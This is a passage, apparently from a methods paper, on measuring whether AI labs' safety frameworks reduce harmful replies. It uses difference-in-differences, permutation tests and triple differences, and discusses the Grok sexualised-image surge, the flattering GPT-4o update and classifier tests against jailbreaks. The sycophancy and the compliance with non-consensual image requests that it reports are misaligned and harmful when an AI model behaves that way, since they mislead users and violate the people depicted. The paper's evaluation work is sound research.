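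*DelusionEval* (2026) takes a similar approach, using participants' own chat transcripts to study how models respond to delusions and threats of harm. GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm in 17% of the relevant cases, GPT-4o in 30%, GPT-4.1 in 20% and GPT-5.4 in 70%. The conversations come from few people, and one of the study's comparisons between models rests on 16 participants. But the increase with GPT-5.4 is large, and if a lab had revised its framework between two such models, readers could easily attribute the increase to the revision.

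These tests can compare old models as long as labs keep them available. But outsiders have no copy of the filters, standing instructions and account rules that surrounded those models at the time, so the tests cannot recreate them. A researcher who wants to measure the deployed system before and after a policy date therefore has to start testing several labs' systems before anyone announces the policy.

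## How much a handful of labs can show

Even if a researcher measures harmful replies the same way at every lab, the estimate of −5 could still be due to chance. To judge this, the researcher needs to know how much rates usually drift without a policy change, and a handful of labs gives little information about that.

### Why a million conversations are not a million observations

A lab's measured rate varies partly through sampling error, the luck of which conversations the count includes, and partly through shifts that all its conversations share. Only sampling error shrinks as conversations accumulate:

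variance of a lab's rate = variance of shared shifts + (variance between conversations ÷ number of conversations)

Suppose shared shifts move each lab's rate by a standard deviation of 2 per 10,000 in each period, independently of the other lab and the other period. Using the four rates in the invented example, the standard error of the −5 is then as follows:

| Conversations per lab in each period | From sampling alone | From shared shifts alone | Total |
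|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 | 4 | 9.0 |
| 1 million | 0.8 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 4 | 4.0 |

An estimate of −5 from a million conversations is only 1.2 times its standard error, and another 99 million conversations would barely change that ratio. A researcher who ignored the shared shifts would calculate a ratio of six and treat the effect as nearly certain.

Statisticians call a group whose members share such influences a cluster. Schochet (2021), in *Statistical Power for Estimating Treatment Effects Using Difference-in-Differences*, finds that what a study can detect depends mainly on the number of clusters, unless each cluster is very small. He suggests identifying the cluster by asking which unit an experimenter would have assigned to the policy in a comparable randomised trial. A lab adopts a safety framework as a whole, so each lab is one cluster.

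### Errors that persist from month to month

Following the same labs for longer adds less information than it seems to. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) showed this in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, using women's wages in the 50 US states from 1979 to 1999. They picked 25 states at random and pretended that these had passed a law in a randomly chosen year. Because the laws were made up, a sound test at the 5% level should find an effect only about 5% of the time. With ordinary standard errors, the test found one 67.5% of the time when it treated each woman as independent, and still about 44% of the time when it allowed for influences shared within a state and year.

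The remaining error came from persistence in wages. A state with unusually high wages one year tended to have them the next, so a run of high-wage years could easily coincide with the years after a fictitious law. When Bertrand and colleagues switched the law on and off at random, false findings fell to 5%.

Harm rates at AI labs probably persist as well, because a model or a popular jailbreak stays in use for weeks. If the correlation between one month's error and the next is 0.5 and fades steadily over longer gaps, the average of 12 months is only as precise as the average of 4.5 independent months. If the correlation is 0.8, it is only as precise as the average of about two.

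A simple remedy is to average each lab's rates before the policy and after it, which leaves one change per lab. Bertrand and colleagues tried this with ten states, using a significance threshold adjusted for the small number of states, and got a false-positive rate of 5.3%. But when they added a 2% effect on wages, the test detected it only 6.5% of the time, barely above the false-positive rate.

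### When only one lab adopts the policy

Researchers usually allow for shared influences and persistence with clustered standard errors, which treat each lab's whole record as one cluster. These fail badly when only one lab adopts the policy, because the method estimates how much adopters vary by comparing them with one another. The regression fits a single adopter's change exactly, so the method treats that change as free of random error.

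Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated the analogous error in a simple comparison of one treated unit with 100 untreated ones. A test at the 5% level found a non-existent effect 84% of the time. With five treated units it still did so 15% of the time.

The method used to calculate a confidence interval can change a study's conclusion. In 1993 the US state of Georgia began paying tuition fees for students with good grades. Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, estimate that this raised college attendance by 7.8 percentage points. Standard errors clustered by state give a 95% confidence interval from 5.8 to 9.7 points. Their own method, which uses the changes in 41 comparison areas to estimate how large a change could arise by chance, gives an interval from −1 to 21, so the scholarship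 may have had no effect.

Every method for so few adopters uses an assumption in place of the missing data. In an early example, *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data* (Donald and Lang, 2007) uses the t-distribution, which requires stronger evidence when the sample is small. The table compares this approach with three alternatives that Alvarez and colleagues review.

| Method | Evidence about chance | Main assumption |
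|---|---|---|
| Donald and Lang | Variation among a few labs | Errors are normally distributed and equally variable at every lab |
| Conley and Taber | Changes at many labs without the policy | The adopter's random changes have the same distribution as theirs |
| Adopter's own history | Its departures from the predicted rate in many earlier periods | Errors behave the same way before and after the policy |
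| Sign changes | Estimates for several adopters | Each estimate is independent and equally likely to err in either direction |

With one change per lab, Donald and Lang's approach leaves two fewer degrees of freedom than there are labs. With only Lab A and Lab B, there are none, so the researcher can't calculate a standard error. With Lab A and two comparison labs, the estimate has to exceed 12.7 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. With seven comparison labs, the threshold falls to 2.4, not far above the 1.96 used for large samples.

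Using the adopting lab's own history removes the need for many labs, but it requires many comparable periods, and each new model makes earlier periods less comparable.

### A permutation test with eight labs

A permutation test doesn't require a formula for the errors. The researcher treats each lab in turn as if it had adopted the policy, then checks how unusual the real adopter's result is by comparison. An earlier version of the paper by Bertrand and colleagues recommends a test of this kind, based on fictitious laws, for samples of any size.

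Suppose harm at Lab A changes by −8, as before, but there are now seven comparison labs, with changes of 0, −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 and −6. Their average is −3, so the estimate for Lab A is still −5. If the researcher instead treats the lab with −6 as the adopter, the other seven labs, including Lab A, average −3.3 and the estimate is −2.7. None of the seven comparison labs, treated as the adopter in this way, has a larger estimated fall than Lab A.

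If the policy had no effect and each of the eight labs was equally likely to have the largest fall in harmful replies, the probability that Lab A would rank first is 1/8. This probability, 0.125, is the one-sided p-value. It would be the same even if Lab A had eliminated harmful replies altogether, because the test uses only the ranking.

| Labs in the study | Smallest p-value with one adopter | Smallest p-value with two adopters |
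|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/28 = 0.036 |
| 12 | 1/12 = 0.083 | 1/66 = 0.015 |
| 20 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 1/190 = 0.005 |

A study with one adopter needs 20 labs to reach the conventional threshold of 0.05. METR counted 12 companies with safety frameworks at the end of 2025. If only one of them revised its framework, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.083.

A second adopter helps a great deal because there are 28 ways to choose two labs from eight, compared with eight ways to choose one. But if both labs adopt after the same scandal, the scandal may also change how people use the labs' products. The test would then count one event as two independent pieces of evidence.

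Donald and Lang's approach gives a one-sided p-value of 0.037 for the same eight labs, with an estimate 2.2 times its standard error of 2.3. This p-value is lower than 0.125 only because the approach assumes normally distributed errors, and seven comparison labs are too few to check that assumption.

### Labs of very different size

The permutation test assumes that, without a policy effect, every lab is equally likely to have the largest fall, but small labs usually have noisier rates. At 20 harmful replies per 10,000, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 4.5 per 10,000 for a lab with 10,000 conversations and 0.45 per 10,000 for one with a million.

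Suppose all eight labs' random changes follow normal distributions with the same average. If Lab A's changes have three times the standard deviation of the others', it will have the largest fall about 33% of the time even if its policy does nothing, compared with 12.5% if all eight labs had the same standard deviation. If Lab A's changes have a third of the others' standard deviation, it will have the largest fall by chance only about 2% of the time, and the test may miss a real improvement.

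Alvarez and colleagues describe a correction that estimates how variability depends on size and rescales each unit's changes, but it needs many comparison units. Hagemann's method works with a few large clusters if the researcher can set a limit on how much more variable the adopter is than the comparison units. The researcher can also report how high that limit could go before the finding stops being significant. For AI labs, this would at least make the assumption visible, although one lab's rate may be less stable than another's for reasons other than size.

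### What rare incidents can reveal

Counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. If incidents occur independently, the variance of a count equals its expected value. If 16 incidents are expected before a policy, and 16 after it when the policy has no effect, the difference between the two counts has a standard error of √(16 + 16), or about 5.7. A policy that prevents a quarter of incidents lowers the second count by 4 on average, which is less than one standard error. A test at the 5% level would detect that fall about 9% of the time.

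Subtracting a comparison lab's change makes the estimate noisier. If that lab's expected count is also 16 incidents in each period, the standard error rises to 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall, the researcher would need about 470 expected incidents per lab in each period. The public list of AI-assisted cyberattacks has only 119 cases in which the model is named, across all labs and nearly four years.

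Even 470 would not be enough if incidents come in bursts, for instance because one criminal group runs several campaigns, or if the labs' underlying rates drift. A year with no incidents does not show that the risk is negligible, because a lab that averages three incidents a year will still have none in about 5% of years.

Griffin and colleagues had similar difficulties when they simulated a single policy's effect on opioid deaths in the 50 US states. When the policy changed deaths by 5%, linear models correctly detected the effect in only 4% to 11% of simulations. The best population-weighted linear model reached 73%, but only when 30 states adopted the policy and it changed deaths by 25%.

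Staggered adoption raises the number of labs a study needs. In one of Schochet's examples, the study covers eight periods, and half the clusters adopt a policy, on two different dates. The study needs 37 clusters to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, a common target in education research. On average across his designs, staggered dates and persistent errors together roughly doubled the number of clusters required. This is partly because early adopters have few periods before the policy, so their starting level is uncertain.

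The smallest detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of clusters. By that rule, it would be about 0.43 standard deviations with eight clusters in Schochet's example if half adopted the policy, or about 0.65 if only one did. These figures are optimistic because his formula relies on large-sample approximations.

Conley and Taber also simulated how often their test would detect a real effect, using 100 groups and a policy effect of one standard deviation of the random shock in each period. The test detected the effect 54% of the time with five adopters, 30% with two and 14% with one. A non-significant result from one lab is therefore weak evidence that its policy failed.

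### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

In a small study, each analysis choice can change the estimate substantially. The estimate is −7 if the researcher compares Lab A only with the three labs that improved least, and −3 if the comparison is with the three that improved most. Someone could defend either group afterwards as "the most similar labs". Dropping a few states from a study of 50 would usually change the estimate much less.

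The researcher also has many choices to make. Seven potential comparison labs can form 127 groups. With five types of harm and three time windows, that makes 1,905 possible analyses, not counting the choice of policy date.

A policy's apparent effect can also depend on which type of harm the researcher measures. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, hateful replies became more common and help with violent wrongdoing less common, so a policy introduced that day could have looked either harmful or beneficial. Suppose a researcher tests five unrelated types of harm at eight equally variable labs, and the policy has no effect. The chance that Lab A has the largest fall in at least one type is 1 − (7/8)⁵, or 49%.

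Registering the analysis in advance would prevent this kind of selection. The researcher publishes a dated plan listing the policy date, the type of harm, the classifier, the time window, the comparison labs and the statistical test. The researcher should also state in the plan how the analysis will change if a comparison lab releases a new model or stops publishing data. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, a researcher could have registered such a plan before seeing the new text.

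Registering the analysis in advance keeps the false-positive rate at its stated level if the test is sound. It does not add labs or separate the policy's effect from that of a model upgrade. It is also less useful for past policy changes, because the researcher may already know how the data turned out. For those changes, it is better to report every reasonable analysis.

Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting p-values from all statistical tests with plausible assumptions. Using the largest p-value is safe if at least one of the tests is valid, but it makes real effects harder to detect. For the eight labs above, the researcher would then report 0.125 from the permutation test, not 0.037.

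### Large and repeated effects

Some effects may be too obvious to need a significance test. Suppose Lab A's rate fell from 20 to 1 on the day it switched on a filter, and no lab's rate had ever moved by more than 6. It would be unreasonable to dismiss that fall because the permutation test gives 0.125, since the test doesn't account for the size of the fall. A fall that large is strong evidence that something changed at Lab A.

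This argument needs a record long enough to show how much the outcome ordinarily varies, with the outcome measured the same way throughout. The fall should also come when the safeguard takes effect, and the researcher should not have found it by searching through hundreds of outcomes. Even then, the size of the fall does not show what caused it. The surge in sexualised images from Grok was too large to be chance, but it is only because we know what the product update did that the surge suggests an effect of the update rather than of xAI's revised framework.

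Smaller effects can be convincing if they recur across labs. Suppose six labs adopt similar policies on different dates, and harm falls at each one relative to its comparison labs. If the policies did nothing and each estimate was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, the chance of six falls would be 1 in 64. Alvarez and colleagues note that a two-sided sign-change test at the 5% level needs at least six adopters. Unlike most methods for a single adopter, this test allows some labs to have noisier rates than others.

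The six results have to be independent, which they would not be if one comparison lab's bad year made several adopters look better. At least some of the labs must also have adopted the policy without upgrading their models. Otherwise, the repetition only strengthens the evidence for the combined effect of the policy and the upgrade.

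## Designs that separate the policy from the model

A safety policy and a model upgrade released on the same day may still apply to different models, topics or users. For example, a new filter may cover an old model as well as its successor, cover weapons but not fraud, or reach users in one country before users elsewhere. A researcher can begin to separate the effects of the two changes wherever one applies without the other. Tsai's two-stage estimator uses such cases from labs that made the two changes on different dates. Most of the alternatives compare groups within one lab, where the groups share the same managers and news coverage, and often the same model.

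### An old model under new rules

Labs often keep an old model available after they release its successor. If a new filter applies to both, the old model gets the policy without the upgrade. Suppose Lab A's old model gave 20 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations before the filter and 15 afterwards, while Lab B's rate fell by 3. The estimated effect of the policy on the old model is −5 − (−3) = −2.

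The policy and the upgrade can now share a date, but the researcher has to assume that without the policy, the old model's rate would have moved in parallel with Lab B's. This is doubtful, because a new model draws users away from the old one, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Suppose 80% of the old model's conversations come from ordinary users, at a rate of 15 harmful replies per 10,000, and 20% come from riskier users, at a rate of 40. If half of the ordinary users move to the new model and all the riskier ones stay, the old model's overall rate rises from 20 to 23.3, even though the model responds to each group as before. That increase would more than offset a policy effect of −2 per 10,000.

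The users who stay on an older model can be a very small group. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. In January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People who pay to keep a particular model probably ask different things than other users do.

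Sending fixed prompts to the old model avoids this problem. Some labs let programmers request a dated version of a model, so a tester can hold the model constant while the lab changes the filters around it. This works only if those filters also apply outside the chat product.

New safeguards may also never reach old models, because a less capable model may not require them. An estimated effect of zero on an old model could mean that the filter was never turned on. Where the filter is on, its effect may differ between the old model and the new one.

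### Harms that the policy covers and harms that it does not

A model upgrade can change every kind of reply, whereas a safety framework covers only a few kinds of harm. The triple difference uses the harms outside the framework to estimate the upgrade's effect.

| Change in harmful replies per 10,000 | Covered harms | Uncovered harms |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A (policy and upgrade) | −8 | −6 |
| Lab B (neither) | −3 | −3 |
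| Lab A's change minus Lab B's | −5 | −3 |

The −3 for uncovered harms is the upgrade's effect, because the policy does not apply to them. Subtracting it from the −5 for covered harms leaves −2 as the policy's effect.

Economists use this design when a policy reaches only people who meet two conditions. Liu (2026), in *Matched Triple-Differences*, gives the example of a Chinese county that began to offer insurance for tobacco crops in 2003. Only households that lived in the county and grew tobacco could get it. If researchers compared only tobacco growers inside and outside the county, they might mistake a change in the local economy for an effect of the insurance. They can use households that did not grow tobacco to estimate how much the local economy mattered. Similarly, researchers studying an AI lab can use harms that the policy does not cover to estimate how much the model upgrade mattered.

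Liu calls the central assumption "parallel gaps". Lab A and Lab B may follow different trends, as long as those trends would have differed by the same amount for covered and uncovered harms without the policy. De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026), in *Three's a crowd*, describe this as a softer requirement than parallel trends, but the triple difference can be biased when an ordinary difference-in-differences is not. Suppose Lab A's upgrade lowered uncovered harms by 3 and had no effect on covered ones. An ordinary difference-in-differences on covered harms would then correctly give the policy's effect as −5, and the triple difference would wrongly give −2.

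The possible errors fit in one formula:

triple difference = a + (b₁ − b₂) − u

Here a is the policy's effect on covered harms, b₁ and b₂ are the upgrade's effects on covered and uncovered harms, and u is any effect of the policy on uncovered harms. The design works if b₁ equals b₂ and u is zero.

Upgrades sometimes improve both kinds of reply. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Astra handles requests for help with planning violent attacks or committing fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it works as an agent. But the rates that Williams and colleagues published for four ChatGPT models suggest that the improvements are often unequal. OpenAI did not revise its framework in that period, so a sound triple difference should be near zero. We can treat help with violent wrongdoing as the covered harm and hate as the uncovered one, and assume that both changed equally at a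 comparison lab.

| Launch | Change in help with violent wrongdoing | Change in hate | Triple difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −15.5 | +26.6 | −42.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.2 | −20.2 | +25.4 |

These figures are per 100,000 replies. Per 10,000, a policy that never existed would seem to have prevented 4.2 harmful replies at the first launch and caused 2.5 at the second. Both errors are larger than the policy's true effect of −2 in the invented example. Before relying on the design, a researcher should run this check on earlier upgrades and choose a harm the policy doesn't cover that has tended to rise and fall with the one it does.

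The two harms should also be about equally common, or the researcher should compare percentage changes. Suppose an upgrade cuts the rate of every kind of harmful reply by 30%. A covered harm with a rate of 1 falls by 0.3, and an uncovered harm with a rate of 20 falls by 6. In levels, the triple difference is −0.3 − (−6) = +5.7, so a policy with no effect would seem to have greatly increased the covered harm. This is likely in real data because frameworks cover rare harms and leave out common ones.

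Policies can also affect harms they were not meant to cover. De Nicolò and colleagues study a special economic zone in southern Italy that gave tax credits to firms in selected industries. They estimate that the zone raised employment by about 6.8% at those firms and by 3.8% at other firms in the zone. They show that an ordinary triple difference understates the first effect because it subtracts the second. If Lab A's new account bans remove some fraudsters as well as people seeking weapons, which lowers uncovered harms by 1, the estimate moves from −2 to −1. If the lab instead moves staff out of fraud prevention and uncovered harms rise by 1, the estimate becomes −3.

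With few labs, the extra subtraction in a triple difference can help or hurt precision. If the random errors in the four changes are independent and equally large, the standard error is about 1.4 times that of an ordinary difference-in-differences. But the triple difference also removes shocks that affect both kinds of harm at a lab equally, as a popular jailbreak might. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) adapts the design to a single treated unit and two control groups, which would suit a study of one lab. That version is still biased if the trends diverge for different reasons in the two comparisons.

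When adoption is staggered, researchers using an ordinary difference-in-differences can pool all the units that have not yet adopted the policy into one comparison group. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna (2025) show in *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* that such pooling can bias a triple difference if the share of eligible cases varies between groups of adopters. Covered harms could easily make up a larger share of the records at one lab than at another. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna recommend making a separate comparison with each group of later adopters or non-adopters, then combining the results.

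### Stricter rules without a new model

A lab sometimes tightens its rules between model releases, usually after a scandal. In January 2026, for example, xAI's social media platform, X, restricted the images that Grok could make. It announced technical measures and limits on who could use the feature, but no new model. If nothing else changed, a before-and-after comparison would show the effect of the restrictions.

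The surge began on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. They estimate that at least 41% of the later images were sexualised images of women. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. On 14 January it said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user.

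*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 images that Grok made between 25 December and 1 January. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Most of the fall had happened by the time X announced its filters, so the announcement is the wrong date for the policy change. Either X had switched the filters on earlier, or something else reduced the share.

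The limit to paying users is one possible cause of the fall, since it changed who was asking for images. AI Forensics found that verified users, who mostly pay for their status, made 22% of the images before the limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If this were the only cause, the share among verified users' images would already have been below 10% in December, and the share among everyone else's would have had to be at least 65% to bring the average up to 53%. A gap that wide is possible but hard to believe, so the change in users probably explains only part of the fall.

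Public pressure is harder to rule out. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the next day Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The British regulator Ofcom opened its own investigation on 12 January, around the time Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Some users may have stopped asking for such images as a result. A craze that multiplied the number of images by 14 would probably have faded anyway, so counting images would exaggerate the effect of the restrictions even more than using the share would.

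Repeating similar requests keeps changes in what users ask for from affecting the comparison. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes tests by nine Reuters journalists, who gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Reuters could not tell whether the model, the policy or randomness caused the drop. If the requests were independent and equally difficult, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

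The journalists also tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused them all. Refusal was therefore technically feasible, but these systems are a poor comparison group for difference-in-differences. Their refusal rates could not rise any further, so they cannot be used to estimate how much Grok would have improved without the restrictions.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok made an image. In about 3% of them, a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. This figure does not continue AI Forensics' earlier series of 53% and 10%, which measured how people in the images were dressed, whatever the user had requested. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases in the 2026 study, so X could have lowered the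 rate noticeably by banning those accounts, without changing the model or its filters.

X's measures probably reduced sexualised images on the platform in the second week of January, but the evidence doesn't show how much each measure contributed. None of them was a revision of xAI's safety framework.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, made a clearer change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it would limit their time in these chats, initially to two hours a day. Adults kept their access, so they could serve as a comparison group on the same product. But the company introduced new age checks and other features for teenagers around the same time, while it faced lawsuits from families and a federal inquiry. There seem to be no public figures on harm to minors before and after the change. The number of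 harmful chats with users registered as minors must have fallen almost automatically, but this would not show whether the teenagers were better off or had moved to another chatbot.

### A new model without a new policy

A model upgrade under an unchanged policy helps show what upgrades do on their own. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the update had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company had last revised its safety framework on 15 April, so the same version applied before, during and after the update.

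The update's withdrawal makes the evidence stronger than an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Suppose there were 20 flattering replies per 10,000 before the update, 30 while it was in use and 21 after it was withdrawn. A gradual trend or a change in users would be unlikely to produce both a rise and a fall on those dates. Subtracting the average of the before and after rates from 30 gives an estimated effect of the update of 9.5 per 10,000. This estimate assumes that withdrawing the update restored the earlier conditions, which would be false if users had meanwhile changed how they wrote to the model.

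The size of the effect is unknown. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not been tracking sycophancy in its pre-release evaluations. It also changed ChatGPT's standing instructions shortly before it restored the old model, so even the reversal combined two changes. The episode does show that an update can change a model's behaviour enough for ordinary users to notice within days, even when the product keeps the same name.

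An effect like this could distort a study of the framework revision ten days earlier. If the update raised the rate by 10 and stayed in use for 3 of the last 15 days of April, it would add 2 to the average for those days and cancel a real policy effect of −2. A researcher who checked only for models with new names would not know why the estimated effect was zero.

### Rules that reach some users first

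Labs sometimes introduce a safeguard in one country, product or customer group before others. If everyone gets the new model at once, its responses to users who don't yet have the safeguard show how it behaves without it. Suppose Lab A upgrades its model everywhere in March but turns on a filter in Country 1 in March and in Country 2 in May. Until May, Country 2 has the new model without the filter.

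| Harmful replies per 10,000 | February | April | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 (filter from March) | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Country 2 (filter from May) | 19 | 13 | 11 |

From February to April, the rate falls by 8 in Country 1 and by 6 in Country 2, so the estimated effect of the filter is −2. From April to June, the rate falls by another 2 in Country 2 and does not change in Country 1, so the estimate is again −2. The control in the second comparison, Country 1, already has the filter, so the comparison is valid only if the filter's effect there has stopped changing. If so, the two results support each other.

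This design assumes that two groups of users at one lab, rather than two labs, would have followed parallel trends. That is usually easier to believe, because both groups use the same model. The upgrade must still affect both groups equally, and it might not if, for example, the new model improved much more in one group's language than in the other's.

Grok's restrictions varied by customer, country and product, and their limits were much less clear in practice than in X's statements. The German broadcaster DW quotes X as saying that it would block images of real people in bikinis and underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), reports suggested that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. In *The Washington Times*, Matthews (2026) reported that free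 users could still edit pictures through a menu that afternoon, although X had said that only subscribers could.

Gaps in enforcement make a safeguard look weaker than it is. If a filter that lowers harm by 2 reaches only half the requests in Country 1, the estimate is −1. That estimate may be right for judging what the lab did, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to enforce the filter properly.

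Countries seldom get a safeguard in random order. X blocked images where they were illegal, and users there may also have had more reason to fear prosecution. Their requests could therefore have fallen more than elsewhere even without the block.

The standalone Grok app offers a comparison within the same company. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that people could still make images there without a subscription after X imposed its limit. The app's users had heard about the same scandal, so the app could help separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the publicity. However, images in the app are private by default, and nobody has published rates for the app from before and after January. People whom X turned away may also have gone to the app, which would exaggerate the benefit of the restrictions on X.

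### Models on either side of a capability threshold

If-then frameworks, which require stricter safeguards for models above a capability threshold, make another comparison possible. Models just above and just below the threshold are almost equally capable, so a sudden drop in harm at the threshold would suggest that the safeguards reduced it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if something else also changes at the threshold, for example if labs sell models above it only to customers they have vetted.

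A difference-in-discontinuities design takes the jump in outcomes at a cutoff after a policy begins and subtracts the jump that existed before. Leventer and Nevo (2026), in *Correcting Invalid Regression Discontinuity Designs Using Multiple Time-Period Data*, illustrate it with a study of Italian towns. Mayors earned higher salaries in towns with at least 5,000 residents, and from 2001 the rules on town finances also changed at 5,000. The jump in 2001 therefore combines the effects of the salaries and the rules. In 2000 only the salaries differed at the cutoff, so researchers can subtract that year's jump from the 2001 jump to estimate the effect of the rules.

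Suppose that before labs had frameworks, models just above the threshold gave 1 fewer harmful reply per 10,000 conversations than models just below it, because their customers were vetted. After labs adopt frameworks, the models above it give 3 fewer. The estimated effect of the frameworks is −3 − (−1) = −2 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. This estimate is valid only if the effect of vetting stayed the same or followed a trend the researcher knows.

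Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki (2026), in *Difference-in-Discontinuities*, show that the method measures the policy's effect only on units at the threshold that are also subject to the other rule. The estimate extends to units without that rule only if the policy and the rule don't interact. An estimate from models that barely need stricter safeguards would be weak evidence about a model as far above the threshold as Astra may be, and would support no certain conclusion about models open to everyone.

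A more basic obstacle is that there are too few models. The Italian study covers 1,122 towns, whereas AI labs have released only a few models close to any threshold. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day with different safeguards, are about the closest available example, and two models are not enough to show a jump at the threshold. Capability also isn't a simple number like population. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards without having determined that it needed them, so the models above the threshold may be the ones that worried staff most, for reasons not reflected in any score.

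Units that cross the cutoff are also a problem. Leventer and Nevo found that 102 of the towns grew from below 5,000 residents to above it, and their tests rejected the assumption that the mix of towns at the cutoff was stable. Dropping those towns would not solve this, because it would remove data near the cutoff, where the method relies on it. An AI model can similarly cross a threshold when its developer retrains it or gives it new tools.

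An age limit suits the method better because a popular chatbot has many users just below and just above 18. Character.AI had developed a separate, more cautious model for minors by the end of 2024, so users on either side of 18 were already getting different models when the company ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025. Subtracting the earlier jump at 18 from the later one would remove the effect of the separate model and leave the effect of the new rule, provided the separate model's effect had not changed.

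Even there, the data would be hard to use. Teenagers can claim to be adults, and new age checks may change which users the company records as 17. Some users turn 18 during the study. Minors without access also have no conversations to grade, so a researcher would need an outcome measured outside the product, such as a survey of their wellbeing.

### Safeguard tests and randomised rollout

A lab can settle some of these questions by running the same model with and without a safeguard. Anthropic published such a test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an early version of the kind of filter the company later introduced under ASL-3. The researchers sent 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The refusal rate on a sample of ordinary requests was 0.38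 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The filtered system also used 23.7% more computing power.

Both conditions used the same model, so an upgrade can't explain the difference. The result applies to real misuse only if the test requests resemble it, and they may not, because real attackers adapt to the filter. The classifiers also cover a narrow subject. If weapons account for 0.1 of the new model's 14 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, a filter that blocks 95% of those lowers the total only to about 13.9.

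A lab that randomly assigns real users doesn't need artificial requests. It keeps a small random share of users on the old rules and gives everyone else the new filter. Both groups use the same model, and news events and viral jailbreaks affect both. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only slightly in other ways. Large numbers of conversations therefore help much more here than in a comparison between labs.

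Suppose the filter lowers the rate from 14 to 12 per 10,000 conversations, and the lab leaves 1% of its traffic unfiltered. If conversations are independent, the lab needs about 277,000 unfiltered conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. A large lab could collect these quickly. It will need more if it assigns whole accounts, as it usually should, and a few accounts produce much of the harm.

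Experiments on real traffic can still fail. Someone who intends harm can keep opening accounts until one is unfiltered, which raises the rate of harmful use in the unfiltered group and makes the filter look more effective than it would be if everyone had it. The lab also has to measure the right outcome. OpenAI tested the flattering version of GPT-4o on a small share of users before releasing it, and the results looked favourable because the test did not measure flattery.

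Neither kind of test measures the effect of the safety framework. Both hold the model fixed, so they miss any extra safety training or delay that the framework caused. They also cannot show whether the lab would have built the same filter without the framework. Measuring the framework's full effect with a randomized experiment would require assigning frameworks to labs at random, which no researcher can do.

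Withholding a safeguard also exposes people to harm. In the example, the 277,000 unfiltered conversations would contain about 55 harmful replies that the filter would have prevented. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the replies are. Medical researchers generally withhold a treatment at random only when experts are unsure whether it does more good than harm. A filter for rude replies could meet that standard, since it may also block many harmless replies, but a filter that reliably stops instructions for suicide or a biological weapon could not.

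A lab can ask adult users to consent to product tests, but the women whose photographs Grok altered had no chance to agree or refuse, and neither do the victims of a cyberattack or a weapon. It would be wrong to leave an effective safeguard off for a random group of users when other people would bear the harm, or when the users are children.

For the most serious risks, leaving a random group of users unfiltered might also violate the policy under study. Withholding safeguards from 1% of users would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to have them in place before it releases a model with High capability.

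Some alternatives withhold less protection from users. A lab that cannot switch on a safeguard everywhere at once can roll it out in random order, so that nobody waits longer than they would have anyway. A lab can also keep its existing protection for all users and randomise only an additional filter of uncertain value. For dangerous requests, the lab can replay recorded conversations with the filter on and off, without sending the new replies to anyone.

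## What the method has shown about voluntary safety codes and platform rules

Outsiders can't switch a lab's safeguards on and off, so they have to work from the harm they can observe. Researchers facing the same limit in other fields have used panel comparisons, which follow many units over time, to judge a voluntary code in the chemical industry, a German law on online hate speech, and Reddit's decision to close two hateful forums. The chemical code most resembles a safety framework, because the companies wrote it themselves and no regulator enforced it.

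### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

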